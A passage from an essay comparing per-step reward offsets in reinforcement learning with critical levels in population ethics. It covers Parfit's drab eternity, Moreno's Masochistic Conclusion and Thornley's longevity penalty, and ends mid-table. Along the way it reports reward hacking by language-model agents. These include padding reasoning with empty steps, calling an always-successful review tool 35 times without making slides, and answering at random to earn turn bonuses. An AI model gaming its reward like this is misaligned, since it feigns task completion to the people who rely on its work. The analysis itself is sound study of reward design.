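Changing the offset by less than one standard deviation took the model from the longest possible paths to almost empty ones. Hou and colleagues conclude that designers should measure the offset instead of guessing it. However, their own method freezes the measured mean after the first epoch and uses it as a fixed offset from then on. With a single reward, it differs from the other settings only in how they chose the offset. A fixed offset can evidently work, but the experiment shows that a good value is hard to find by trial in steps of 0.2.

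The learning method matters as well as the offset. In another experiment, on film data, Hou and colleagues gave five methods the same centered rewards.

| Learning method | Average path length, epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, which credits each step with the whole path's reward | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| GRPO, which compares whole paths for the same user | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
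| A2C, which learns a separate estimate of future reward | 1.8 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Reward-to-go, which credits each step only with later rewards | 1.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| ProRL, which compares later rewards at the same step | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

All five had the same rewards, so the differences in length come from how they learned. GRPO stayed at ten items even though centering had removed the average gain from an extra step.

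### Whether the fault lies in learning or in the optimum

Hou and colleagues accept that the best policy under the original rewards may produce long paths, but they attribute the problem to the learning process. They argue that the paths the model samples early in training vary more in length than in quality, so the quickest way to raise the reward is to add items. The model then settles on long, poor paths and never finds the good ones.

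Their results on the book data support this. Without centering, the average acceptance probability was 0.836, the gain in log probability 1.88, and the gain in rank 1,002. With centering, these rose to 0.857, 2.98 and 1,383. The original reward is a weighted sum of the three measures with positive weights, so the centered model did better even on the reward the uncentered model was trained to maximize. On the other two datasets, centering improved both measures of guidance but lowered the acceptance probability, from 0.97 to 0.85 on films and from 0.94 to 0.56 on games. Which model did better on the original reward there depends on the weights.

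But subtracting a mean also changes which policy is best, as any per-step offset can when path length varies. Suppose five items in a row would add 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to a path's score. Under the original rewards, the best path includes all five. Subtracting their mean of 0.38 makes the last three rewards negative, so the best path stops after two.

A designer could restore the original optimum by adding back, at the end of the path, everything that was subtracted, as in the correction by Forbes and colleagues. With ProRL's learning method, this would undo centering completely. The method compares the sum of rewards from step t onwards with the average for other paths that reach step t. If the designer subtracts c at every step and adds the total back at the end, each of these sums rises by c(t − 1). The increase is the same for every path being compared, so the model learns exactly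 as it would without centering. Centering therefore works for this method by changing the objective, although on the book data the resulting policy was also better by the old objective.

If the rewards never stop, adding a constant to each one doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can still affect learning. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* that subtracting a constant from every reward makes an agent explore more, much as starting with optimistic value estimates does, while adding a constant makes it more cautious. In a maze with a single reward at the goal, the agent learned faster with a negative shift than with a standard bonus for visiting rare states.

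### Learned rewards that are always positive or always negative

An offset can also enter through the formula for a learned reward. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's steps from the expert's, and the agent gets higher rewards for steps that resemble the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) compared three common reward formulas in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert.

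| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas increase with D, so they give more reward to steps that look more like the expert's. They differ in how a step's reward compares with that of ending the episode, which is usually zero. The first makes every step at least as good as ending, while the second makes every step worse than ending unless D is exactly 1. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these effects survival bias and termination bias.

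Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which an agent with an always-positive reward can earn a higher return by looping than by copying the expert exactly. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and then to the goal. The ideal discriminator for this agent gives a reward of 0.69 for moving from state 1 to state 2, zero for moving back, and 1.10 for entering the goal. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, while the route with the loop has a return of about 2.44.

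On tasks that reward survival, the same bias can look like successful imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. The agent therefore got a living reward of 0.69 at every step, whatever it did. Without any demonstrations, it reached an episode reward of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and did better than an agent trained to copy the demonstrations directly.

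They also tested a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With the always-positive reward and the usual zero after the episode ended, the agent failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations. With their full method, it learned quickly.

Kostrikov and colleagues' method gives the discriminator examples of the absorbing state that follows the end of an episode, marked to distinguish it from ordinary states. The agent then gets a learned reward in the absorbing state instead of zero. If the learned rewards rise by the same constant before and after the end, the effective critical level stays the same. The researchers also tried adding the absorbing state's whole future reward to the last step, which is mathematically equivalent but made learning much less stable in practice.

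The 2020 paper instead recommends rewards that can be positive or negative, like the third formula, and describes them as unbiased. Kostrikov and colleagues had found that such rewards weren't enough to remove the bias. Early in training, the discriminator can easily identify the agent's steps, so D is low and most rewards are negative. The agent then gets a higher return by ending the episode than by continuing to imitate badly. Since the reward is zero after the episode ends, the critical level is at D = 0.5, where the discriminator can't tell the agent from the expert.

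*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that the problem in the earlier pit example can arise in tasks that can end in success or death. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this problem with a three-state task. An agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third and finish early. One version gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives −1. An algorithm that always ends early does well on the second version and badly on the first, so running both reveals a bias that one version alone could miss.

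### Language models paid for each reasoning step

A designer can reward a language model's final answer to a mathematics problem or score every step of its reasoning. A process reward model is a second model that estimates whether each step is correct. If its scores run from 0 to 1 and training adds them up, almost any extra step raises the return.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained the same small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with different rewards and compared the results on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

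| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer plus step scores | 11.16% |
| The same, with Clip | 30.30% |
| The same, with Delta | 30.68% |
| The same, with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The model trained on summed step scores produced more and more short steps that contributed nothing, some just a single word or emoji. One such answer had a return of 146, although a correct final answer added only 5. The 11.16 percent figure is from the first epoch because accuracy fell further after that.

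Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. The threshold works like a critical level, except that steps above it earn nothing, so padding can't raise the total. Delta replaces each score with its difference from the next one. When these differences are summed, the later scores cancel, much as in potential-based shaping, leaving only the first step's score and the reward for a correct answer. Unlike in shaping, the model chooses that first step, so Delta can still change the best policy, but it removes the reward for length. The gains over rewarding the answer alone are under one point, so the main benefit of both remedies is preventing the collapse.

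Gao and colleagues also calculated returns for correct solutions they had padded with repeated or meaningless steps. With a constant penalty per step, some padded solutions still had higher returns than the originals. The penalty deters padding only if it exceeds the score of the added steps, and the process reward model gave some empty steps high scores.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, valued an answer by its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores, so an extra step could never raise its value. With summed scores, training of a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 its average over five benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 before training. With the lowest score, training was stable for 200 updates and the best version averaged 49.3. Adding rewards for correct answers on a tenth of the problems raised this average to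 53.3.

Even with the minimum, a model trained without the correct-answer rewards eventually learned to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or empty ones. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it scored each step without information about whether more would follow.

In another version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other answers from every step. This resembles ProRL's centering, but it led the model to write its whole answer as a single step. The method valued an answer by its worst step, so extra steps brought no average gain for the subtraction to cancel, and the subtraction acted only as a penalty on each step. Subtracting a mean offsets the incentive to add steps only when each added step brings about that much reward.

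### Penalties for turns and tool calls

Language models that work as agents use search engines, run code or ask questions over several turns, and each turn takes time and money. A designer can penalize each turn with the critical-level formula. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) describes an assistant that questions a user before answering and receives a reward of F₁ − λL for the whole conversation. F₁ measures how much of the needed information the assistant has obtained, and L is the number of turns, so λ is the critical level for a turn.

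*Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) compares agents trained with and without a length penalty on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for hard-to-find information.

| Training | Accuracy | Average turns | Tokens on easy questions | Tokens on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.50% | 5.41 | 3,532 | 4,065 |
| Length penalty | 22.58% | 4.66 | 2,708 | 3,426 |
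| Distillation, one of three versions | 29.60% | 4.93 | 2,147 | 4,035 |

The penalty reduced the number of turns by 14 percent, but accuracy fell by nearly seven points. The agent also wrote fewer tokens on both hard and easy questions. The table includes a version that used distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher model's outputs. This version cut tokens by 39 percent on easy questions and hardly changed them on hard ones, while accuracy stayed the same. Another version reached 31.65 percent accuracy but used more turns than the agent without a penalty.

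Another remedy is to make the penalty depend on the difficulty of the question. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, have the model attempt each question 16 times, with at least two attempts that use no tools. If d is the share of attempts that fail, they multiply an attempt's reward by

d + (1 − d)e^(−βx),

where x is the number of tool calls beyond the fewest in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Attempts without tools keep their full reward. With β = 1, two extra calls leave 35 percent of the reward if three quarters of the attempts succeed, but 78 percent if only a quarter do. Because the penalty multiplies the reward, a wrong answer worth zero stays at zero. The agent can't gain by giving up early, as it could with a fixed charge per call.

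When Chen and colleagues removed this penalty and kept the rest of their method, tool calls on the question-answering test HotpotQA rose from 1.99 to 3.49 per question, and the answers' F₁ score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. On MATH, calls barely changed, from 1.03 to 1.06, while accuracy fell from 90.0 to 87.6 percent. In these tests the penalty reduced calls without lowering accuracy, although larger values of β did lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues argue that a uniform penalty can teach agents to avoid tools even on hard questions. They didn't train an agent with one for comparison, but the loss of accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fits their argument.

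*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes unproductive steps instead of all steps. On two sets of 128 test games, the penalized agent took 30.3 and 32.1 actions per episode, compared with 33.8 and 34.4 for the same agent without the penalty. Among the games that only one of the two agents won, the penalized agent won far more. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

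### Failures reported without a controlled comparison

Other reports describe individual runs, without a matching run that isolates the effect of the per-step reward. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about long videos by requesting frames over several turns. With a reward of 0.2 for every turn, the average number of turns rose to just over three, as one would expect from a living reward, but around update 270 the average suddenly collapsed. The model had learned to write just enough valid syntax to get another turn and then answer at random. A living reward alone would not explain the collapse, which the paper attributes to the instability of training over many turns, made worse by the reward.

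*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, passes on a report that simple per-turn rewards made a tool-using agent up to 14 percentage points worse. After the rewards were recalibrated to match the quality of the actions, an agent that had taken 56 turns without a correct action took 28 turns and got every action right. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) warns that models repeat early reasoning steps to collect partial credit. It recommends a penalty of 0.3 for going in circles without reaching the answer, but does not test it.

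The clearest case of an agent collecting a per-step bonus without doing its task is in *Learning to Present* (2026), which describes a model that makes slides by calling software tools. Each successful call earned 0.01. Calls to the tools that did useful work could fail and earn a negative reward, but calls to the slide-review tool always succeeded. Late in training, the model called the review tool on all 35 turns, made no slides and collected 0.35. The run also lacked the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, so the bonus may not have been the only cause.

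## What critical levels imply when the unit is a moment

The slide-making model's 35 pointless tool calls were clearly a failure, because its developers wanted slides. It is harder to say whether a long stretch of barely pleasant time in a human life could make up for the lack of anything better. It could if we add up the welfare in each moment, but a critical level for moments may change that answer.

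*The (im)possibility of prudence* (Moreno, 2025) treats this as a problem in population ethics, with the moments of one life in place of the people in a population. Prudence here means balancing one's own welfare over time. Moreno divides a life into periods of equal length and scores how well the person fares in each, with zero as neutral. A life is then an ordered list of numbers of varying length, like the rewards in an episode.

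As with episodes, the critical level doesn't affect the comparison between two equally long lives. In one of Moreno's examples, painful dental treatment gives a person welfare of −5 now and 10 later, while avoiding it gives 10 now and −50 later. The totals are 5 and −40, so treatment is better by 45 at any critical level. Moreno notes that some philosophers compare only lives of equal length, for which sums and averages also give the same ranking.

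### A century of ecstasy or an eternity of muzak

If c is zero, adding a moment improves a life whenever the moment's welfare is positive. Parfit tested this by comparing two futures. The Century of Ecstasy is another 100 years of extremely high quality. The Drab Eternity never ends and is always barely worth living, with nothing bad in it and only muzak and potatoes to enjoy. If a year of ecstasy has welfare 100 and a drab year has welfare 1, the century adds up to 10,000, and the drab life passes that total after 10,000 years. The Drab Eternity therefore counts as the better future, which is the single-life version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

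Parfit preferred the century of ecstasy. He accepted that every drab day would be worth living but denied that any number of them could be as good for him. To hold this view, he must reject adding up the value of each day, because if each drab day has the same positive value, enough of them will exceed any finite total. Raising the value of ecstasy only increases the number of drab days needed. If a year of ecstasy is worth a million drab years, the drab life matches the century after 100 million years.

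Discounting avoids the result. With γ at 0.99 per year, the century is worth about 6,340 and the Drab Eternity only 100. The drawback is that an eternity of ecstasy that begins after 500 neutral years is then worth about 66, less than one year of ecstasy now.

Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, find the single-life conclusion less counterintuitive than the one about populations, and they argue for it. To illustrate their argument, we can start with a life of 100 years at welfare 100. Adding 999,900 years at welfare 1 seems at least as good for the person. The average over the million years is about 1.01. Making every year equally good and raising the average to 1.02 seems better still. By transitivity, a million years at 1.02 is better than 100 years at 100. A positive critical level blocks the first step. If c is 2, each added year at welfare 1 subtracts 1 from the life's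 value.

One reason to accept the conclusion for a single life is that the same person receives all the welfare, so later moments can compensate for earlier ones. In a huge population, no one enjoys all the small amounts of welfare together. Moreno suspects that people are also drawn to the longer life because they value living long, and tries to remove this influence by making each period last a million years. One life consists of three periods at the highest level. The other begins with three periods of agonizing torture, followed by as many periods as we like just above neutral. With c at zero, the life that begins with torture is better if it goes on long enough. Moreno finds this extremely repugnant but grants that such fanciful cases may mislead our intuitions.

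### The Masochistic Conclusion

A positive critical level can rank a life that is bad throughout above a longer one that is good throughout. Moreno sets c at 20 and compares four moments at welfare 10 with a single moment at −10. Their values are

4 × (10 − 20) = −40 and −10 − 20 = −30,

so the bad life ranks higher. Moreno calls this the Masochistic Conclusion, after the Sadistic Conclusion about populations. Three moments at 10 would tie with the bad life, and more of them make the comparison worse. A hundred moments at 10 have a value of −1,000, which puts them below a single moment at −979.

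Moreno considers this even more troubling than the Sadistic Conclusion. Lives with low positive welfare might be good for the people living them without making the population better, but the good moments in a single life would have to count against the life of the person who enjoys them. Moreno also rejects using a range of levels, because it would make the two lives incomparable when the good one seems clearly better.

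*The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics* (Subramanian 2023) defends critical levels against the original objection. Anyone who dislikes the Repugnant Conclusion already thinks it regrettable to add a great many lives barely worth living, so preferring to add a few miserable lives instead only means judging one bad thing less bad than another. To use this defense for moments, we would have to say that four moments at 10 are bad for the person, even though a positive number means they are good for the person.

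Taking the average avoids the worst of this problem. An average of positive numbers is positive, so an entirely bad life never ranks above an entirely good one. But Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that adding a few bad moments can lower a life's average less than adding many mildly good ones. If a life has ten moments at 10, adding ten at 1 lowers the average to 5.5, while adding one at −10 lowers it only to about 8.2.

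### When bad moments count as gains

If c is −2, a moment at −1 adds 1 to a life's value. Three such moments are worth 3, while one moment at 0.5 is worth 2.5, so an entirely bad life again ranks above an entirely good one. Mild suffering can outrank ecstasy if it lasts long enough. The Century of Ecstasy is now worth 100 × 102 = 10,200, while 10,201 years at −1 are worth 10,201.

Thomas Nagel thought that experience itself has positive value, so a life can be worth living even when the bad things in it outweigh the good. In *The Neutrality of Life*, Lee gives the simplest version of such a view, which adds a fixed value *a* for every year lived to the value of what the life contains. This has the same form as a living reward of *a* per year, or a critical level of −*a*.

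Lee objects that the view makes an endless empty life better than an excellent life of normal length. An empty life consists of neutral gray experiences, with no pleasure, pain or anything else good or bad. Because the view gives every year a fixed value, the empty life's total grows without limit, while the excellent life's total is finite. This conclusion is harder to accept than Parfit's case, where the drab life at least includes muzak and potatoes.

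Life itself could instead have a single value, b, however long it lasts. Giving every life the same b doesn't change how lives rank, but it can change which ones are worth living. Lee uses a life expectancy of 73 years. If b is just large enough to outweigh 73 years of mildly negative experience, it also outweighs one minute of suffering that is about 38 million times as bad per minute. A life consisting only of that minute would count as worth living. Lee concludes that life itself has no value, positive or negative.

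### Why the level for a moment should be zero

Blackorby and colleagues show how the sign of the critical level depends on two principles about adding people whose existence doesn't affect anyone else:

- Pareto plus: adding a life with positive welfare is always an improvement.
- The negative expansion principle: adding a life with negative welfare always makes things worse.

If every population has a critical level, and making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement, then Pareto plus holds exactly when no critical level is positive, and negative expansion holds exactly when none is negative.

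The proof also works for moments. Suppose c is 20. Adding a moment at 20 leaves a life as good as before, and adding one at 10 is worse than adding one at 20. So adding a moment at 10 makes the life worse even though the moment's welfare is positive, and Pareto plus fails. If c is zero or negative, every positive moment is above c, so adding one improves the life. Reversing the signs shows that negative expansion holds only if c is zero or positive, so both principles hold only when c is zero.

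Blackorby and colleagues reject Pareto plus for populations because it seems to treat people who never exist as having interests. This argument doesn't apply to moments, because the person exists whether or not their life continues. Blackorby and colleagues themselves say that someone can gain or lose by surviving a life-threatening illness. Pareto plus is therefore easier to defend for moments than for lives, and together with negative expansion it sets the critical level for a moment at zero.

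One might object, with Epicurus, that death generally doesn't harm the person who dies. In "A Life Worth Living", a chapter of *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome rejects the related view that extending a life is normally neither better nor worse. This view implies that every welfare level is neutral.

If neutral means equally good, adding a year to a life can't be neutral at two different welfare levels. Broome uses this argument about adding people, and Cullity sets it out in a review of *Weighing Lives*, but it applies to moments too. Suppose that adding a year at welfare 10 leaves a life exactly as good as before, and so does adding a year at welfare 1. The two extended lives must then be equally good. But they differ only in the last year, which is better in one of them, so they can't be.

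### Moreno's impossibility theorem

Moreno adapts a theorem of Arrhenius's about populations to prove that no ranking of lives, with or without a critical level, can satisfy all six of the following conditions.

- Transitivity: the ranking is transitive.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two lives are equally long and each has constant welfare, the one with higher welfare is better.
- Dominance Addition: raising the welfare of every existing moment and adding more moments with positive welfare doesn't make a life worse.
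- General Non-Elitism: raising enough worse moments to a given level can make up for lowering one moment to that level from one unit above.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: raising enough moments from just above zero to a very high level can make up for lowering one moment by one unit.
- Non-Repugnance: for some excellent life and some stretch of suffering, no number of barely positive moments added to the suffering makes a better life than the excellent one.

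In outline, the proof turns an excellent life into a mostly drab one through a series of changes that seem acceptable:

1. Raise every moment of the excellent life slightly. By Egalitarian Dominance, this is better.
2. Raise every moment again and add a huge number of moments just above zero. By Dominance Addition, this is no worse.
3. Lower some of the added moments one unit at a time until they are deep in the negative range. For each unit lost, raise enough of the other added moments to a very high level. By General Non-Extreme Priority, this is no worse.
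4. Lower the very high moments one unit at a time, and each time raise enough of the remaining low moments to the new level. By General Non-Elitism, this is no worse. Continue until only the suffering and a great many barely positive moments remain.

By transitivity, the final life is better than the excellent one. The same steps work for any excellent life and any amount of suffering, which contradicts Non-Repugnance.

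Summing welfare with the critical level c at zero violates only Non-Repugnance. A critical level high enough to make barely positive moments count as losses violates Dominance Addition instead. An agent that maximizes an undiscounted sum of rewards has only these two options if a moment's reward depends only on its welfare and rises with it. Any such sum satisfies the other four conditions.

Moreno considers three ways out that don't rely on a simple sum:

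- Giving up transitivity. On this view, small gains can't add up to outweigh a much larger one. In Moreno's example, gains of 40 can outweigh one of 60, and gains of 20 can outweigh one of 40, but gains of 20 can't outweigh one of 60. The resulting rankings can go in a circle.
- Giving up General Non-Elitism. This view distinguishes important welfare from trivial welfare, and no amount of trivial welfare can outweigh a large enough difference in important welfare. It is close to Parfit's claim about ecstasy, but it can also rank a short, very happy life above an endless one that is decently happy.
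- Giving up General Non-Extreme Priority. Here only unbearable suffering has this special status, and all other welfare adds up in the usual way.

Moreno doesn't endorse any of them outright, but thinks that singling out unbearable suffering best balances two intuitions: that long, somewhat dull lives have high value, and that this value can't compensate for every torturous moment.

### Charging by the life or by the moment

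Blackorby and colleagues apply critical levels only to whole lives, because applying them to shorter periods would lead to bad decisions about ending lives. In their example, the critical level is 2 and two people have lifetime welfare of 4 and 1. The population's value is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. Ending the worse-off person's life early, which reduces their lifetime welfare to 0, would lower the value to (4 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 0. If that person had never existed, the value would be 2. It would have been better not to create this person, but ending their life early makes things worse.

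A critical level for each moment removes this distinction. Suppose someone can live ten more years with welfare 1 in each. With a lifetime critical level of 2, living on adds 10 to the population's value, because the 2 is subtracted whether or not the person lives on. With a critical level of 2 per year, living on adds 10 × (1 − 2) = −10, so it would be better to die now. An agent that jumps into a pit to avoid further step penalties increases its total reward in the same way.

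A lifetime critical level corresponds to a fixed penalty subtracted from the return of each episode. If the agent has only one episode, the penalty gives it no reason to finish sooner or later, because the amount is the same however long the episode lasts. The penalty affects the agent's choices only when the agent can change the number of episodes, as with the reset penalty in repeated tasks.

Broome's theory keeps the two levels separate. As Cullity explains, Broome sets the zero of momentary welfare at the level where it would be neither better nor worse for the person to go on living. Lifetime welfare is the sum over all moments. Broome then subtracts a separate critical level, which Bykvist (2007) writes as v, once for each life. A life with momentary welfare w₁, …, w_T therefore contributes

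w₁ + … + w_T − v

to the value of a population. With a level of c for each moment, it would contribute

w₁ + … + w_T − cT.

The following table compares a charge of 50 per life with a charge of 2 per year.

| Life | Total welfare | After subtracting 50 per life | After subtracting 2 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years at 3 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 years at 3 | 240 | 190 | 80 |
| 25 years at 1 | 25 | −25 | −25 |
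| 80 years at 1 | 80 | 30 | −80 |

A critical level of 50 per life and one of 2 per year subtract the same amount from a life of 25 years. But if each year has welfare 1, living to 80 instead of 25 raises the life's value by 55 under the per-life level and lowers it by 55 under the per-year level.

Summing over moments is open to question. Cullity gives the example of Nelson Mandela, whose welfare was low in prison on Robben Island but whose life as a whole was better for having overcome that hardship. Broome might reply that Mandela's later success made the prison years good for him at the time. Cullity finds this hard to accept, and it would mean that the value of the whole life determines the value of its moments, which is the reverse of how the theory was meant to work. The return in reinforcement learning is a sum by definition, so the example only casts doubt on using it to measure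 how well a life goes.

### Thornley's longevity penalty

If the critical level is subtracted once per life, total value depends on where one life ends and another begins. Thornley imagines a machine that can replace any number of Emile's cells with those of a different person. Emile lives a stretch of life worth 5 before entering, and whoever comes out lives a stretch worth 4. Suppose welfare is additive and the critical level is 4. The total value is then 9 − 4 = 5 if the two stretches form one life, but (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1 if they are separate lives.

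If there is always a definite answer to whether a life has continued, then at some point replacing a few more cells must turn one life into two and lower the value from 5 to 1. If Emile had stayed out of the machine and lived a life worth 8 or 6, the value would have been 4 or 2, respectively. Replacing those few cells therefore changes the outcome from better than the life worth 8 to worse than the life worth 6.

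To remove this jump while keeping the full charge for every separate life, the value must be 1 in both cases. The combined life must then have a welfare of 5 instead of 9, so joining the two stretches has to cost 4. Thornley calls this cost a longevity penalty. Each moment is also a stretch of life, so a life of T moments incurs the penalty T − 1 times. Subtracting the critical level for the life as well gives

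w₁ + … + w_T − 4(T − 1) − 4 = w₁ + … + w_T − 4T.

This is the formula for a critical level of 4 per moment. The value no longer depends on how many lives the moments make up, but a person whose next moment would be worth less than 4 would do better to die now. Thornley calls this implausible. Setting the critical level at zero also removes the jump, without penalizing longer lives.

If we subtract a critical level of 4 from each moment, total value also depends on how finely we divide time. Splitting a moment worth 10 into two worth 5 leaves total welfare unchanged but raises the amount subtracted from 4 to 8. Thornley describes a similar problem for lives, the Blinking Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose that any break in a person's existence, however brief, ends one life and starts another. A wonderful life with enough breaks then ranks below an awful one. For example, a life with a total welfare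 of 100, split into 50 pieces, has a value of 100 − 50 × 4 = −100.

For moments, we can set the critical level per unit of time, so that dividing a moment in two doesn't change the total we subtract. Similarly, if a robot starts choosing actions twice as often, its designer should halve the penalty per step. If we did the same for lives, the critical level would apply to moments instead of whole lives.

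### If a step penalty only prices time

These objections apply only if the numbers measure someone's welfare, and a reward doesn't have to. The maze robot's penalty of 0.01 per step may stand for the electricity it uses or the time people spend waiting for it.

If so, the Masochistic Conclusion is harmless. Suppose a machine costs 20 an hour to run. A four-hour job that brings in 10 an hour loses 40 overall, while a one-hour job that causes 10 in damage loses 30. An owner who has to accept one should choose the one-hour job. Subramanian's defense works here because bringing in 10 an hour is a real loss when the machine costs 20.

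The other objections about welfare are also less convincing here. Many small profits can reasonably add up to more than one large profit. A subsidy of 2 an hour can make a loss of 1 worth accepting. A longevity penalty of 4 is a running cost, so it makes sense to stop work that doesn't cover it.

The agent may still end episodes too early, because the advice works only if the rewards are set correctly. In the earlier pit example, a penalty of 2 per step may correctly value the robot's time. But if a reward of −10 understates the cost of replacing the robot, the agent will still destroy it to save time. The search agents trained with a length penalty lost nearly seven points of accuracy, which was not worth the reduction in length, whether or not we interpret their rewards as welfare.

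This reply also fails if the rewards do measure someone's welfare. Suppose a program chooses treatments for a seriously ill patient. Its reward each month is the patient's welfare, and the episode ends when the patient dies. If the designer adds a step penalty of 2 to speed up treatment, each month with welfare 1 adds −1 to the return, so the return is higher if the patient dies sooner. Blackorby and colleagues wanted to avoid this kind of advice. Applying the penalty to each month of treatment, instead of each month of life, would account for the doctors' time without penalizing survival itself.

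### If the critical level only moves the zero

Another reply is that only the value of ending gives a reward a neutral point. As shown earlier, the ranking of episodes depends only on how each step's reward compares with the value of a step after the end. A critical level of 20 may therefore only mark the point at which a moment becomes better than nothing.

Broome (1993) supports this way of thinking in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, where he argues that calling something good always means saying it is better than something else. If we say that a living person's life is good, we may mean that it is better for them to go on living than to die now. Comparing the longer life with the shorter one determines where the zero lies.

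With this zero, a moment has positive welfare exactly when living it is better than not living it, so the critical level for a moment is zero by definition. If c is 20 in Moreno's example, the four moments at 10 are worse than not living and should each count as −10, while the moment at −10 should count as −30. Both lives are then bad throughout, and preferring a total of −30 to one of −40 isn't masochistic. The longevity penalty also disappears, because a moment that is better not lived can't have positive welfare.

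Whether this answers Moreno depends on whether welfare also has its own zero. Broome describes one based on the empty life. Pleasure and pain each have a natural zero, so we can identify a moment that contains neither, nor anything else good or bad, without comparing it with death. This is similar to Blackorby and colleagues' neutral life, which is as good for the person as a life without experiences.

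A moment with ten units of pleasure and no pain is good compared with an empty moment, but a critical level of 20 implies that it is better not to live it. Changing the numbers doesn't remove this implication, so Moreno's and Thornley's objections still hold for anyone who measures welfare from the empty life. Broome notes that one can ask whether it would be better if someone with an empty life had never lived, so the welfare level of an empty life may differ from the level at which living is neutral. But it is hard to believe that the two levels could be so far apart that clearly pleasant moments aren't worth living.

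Rewards have no equivalent of the empty moment. A reward of 10 gives the agent a reason to continue only if it is more than the agent would get by stopping. Martin and colleagues suggest that, in a certain sense, the range of possible rewards determines how strongly their ideal agent is driven to preserve itself. For rewards that don't measure welfare, moving the zero therefore answers both the Masochistic Conclusion and the longevity penalty. But moving the zero only redescribes the rewards an agent already has. Adding a step penalty while leaving the terminal state at zero can still change the ranking.

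Moving the zero doesn't avoid the single-life Repugnant Conclusion. If c is 20, moments at 21 count as 1, and enough of them still outrank any finite period of ecstasy. For populations, Broome can soften the conclusion by distinguishing a life barely worth continuing from a life barely worth adding. If v is high, the lives in the huge population may have to be very satisfactory for adding them to be an improvement. Within a single life, adding a moment is the same as continuing the life, so there is no second level to raise. Raising the one level far enough to exclude drab moments would mean that mildly pleasant moments aren't worth living, which Moreno objects to.

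Anyone who uses surveys to decide how much good it does to extend people's lives has to choose a neutral point, the rating that counts as zero. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effects on welfare, considers this choice for life satisfaction rated from 0 to 10. If the neutral point is 5, ten more years at 4 count as −10, and extending the lives of a substantial number of people worldwide would be bad. If it is 0, the same ten years count as 40, but no life can be bad, even one of constant agony. The institute notes that any choice between 0 and 5 is arguably arbitrary.

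## Ranges of critical levels and agents that do not compare lengths

If any single neutral point between 0 and 5 is arbitrary, one option is to use a range instead. Broome objected in 1992 that a single critical level for populations is hard to identify and justify. According to *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025), Blackorby and Donaldson replied the same year by proposing an interval of levels. On this critical-range view, one population is at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good at every critical level in the range. If neither is at least as good as the other, the two are incomparable.

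Thornley applies a range of critical levels from 0 to 4 to the welfare levels behind episodes A and B. B is better at a critical level of 0 and A is better at 4, so the two are incomparable.

The view reflects a common intuition that adding a person is neither good nor bad in itself over a range of welfare levels. It also weakens the two main objections to a single critical level. With a range from 0 to 4, no population of lives at welfare 1 is better than a population of excellent lives, because it is worse when the critical level is 4. Miserable lives never rank above good ones either, because they are worse when the critical level is 0. However, the view leaves many such cases unranked, which is why Moreno rejects it for single lives.

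Thornley writes in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that defenders of critical ranges disagree about what it means for two populations to be unranked. Broome holds that it is indeterminate which population is better. The philosophers Mozaffar Qizilbash and Wlodek Rabinowicz hold that the two are on a par, which Rabinowicz takes to mean that it is permissible to prefer either.

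A range of critical levels differs from uncertainty about the level. Suppose a designer thinks the right penalty c for a robot's time is between 0 and 4 per step, with every value equally likely. The average of G − cT over these values is G − 2T, which ranks all episodes. Uncertainty about the critical level therefore still results in a single level, at least for someone who maximizes expected value.

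### The rule for steps

With a single critical level, the longer of two episodes is better when its extra return per extra step exceeds that level. A range from a to b gives three cases:

- If the extra return per extra step is above b, the longer episode is better.
- If it is below a, the shorter episode is better.
- If it is between a and b, the episodes are incomparable.

The table compares episode A, which has one step with reward 5, with different versions of B. The range is again 0 to 4.

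| Reward for each of B's three steps | B's extra return | Extra return per extra step | Better episode |
|---|---|---|---|
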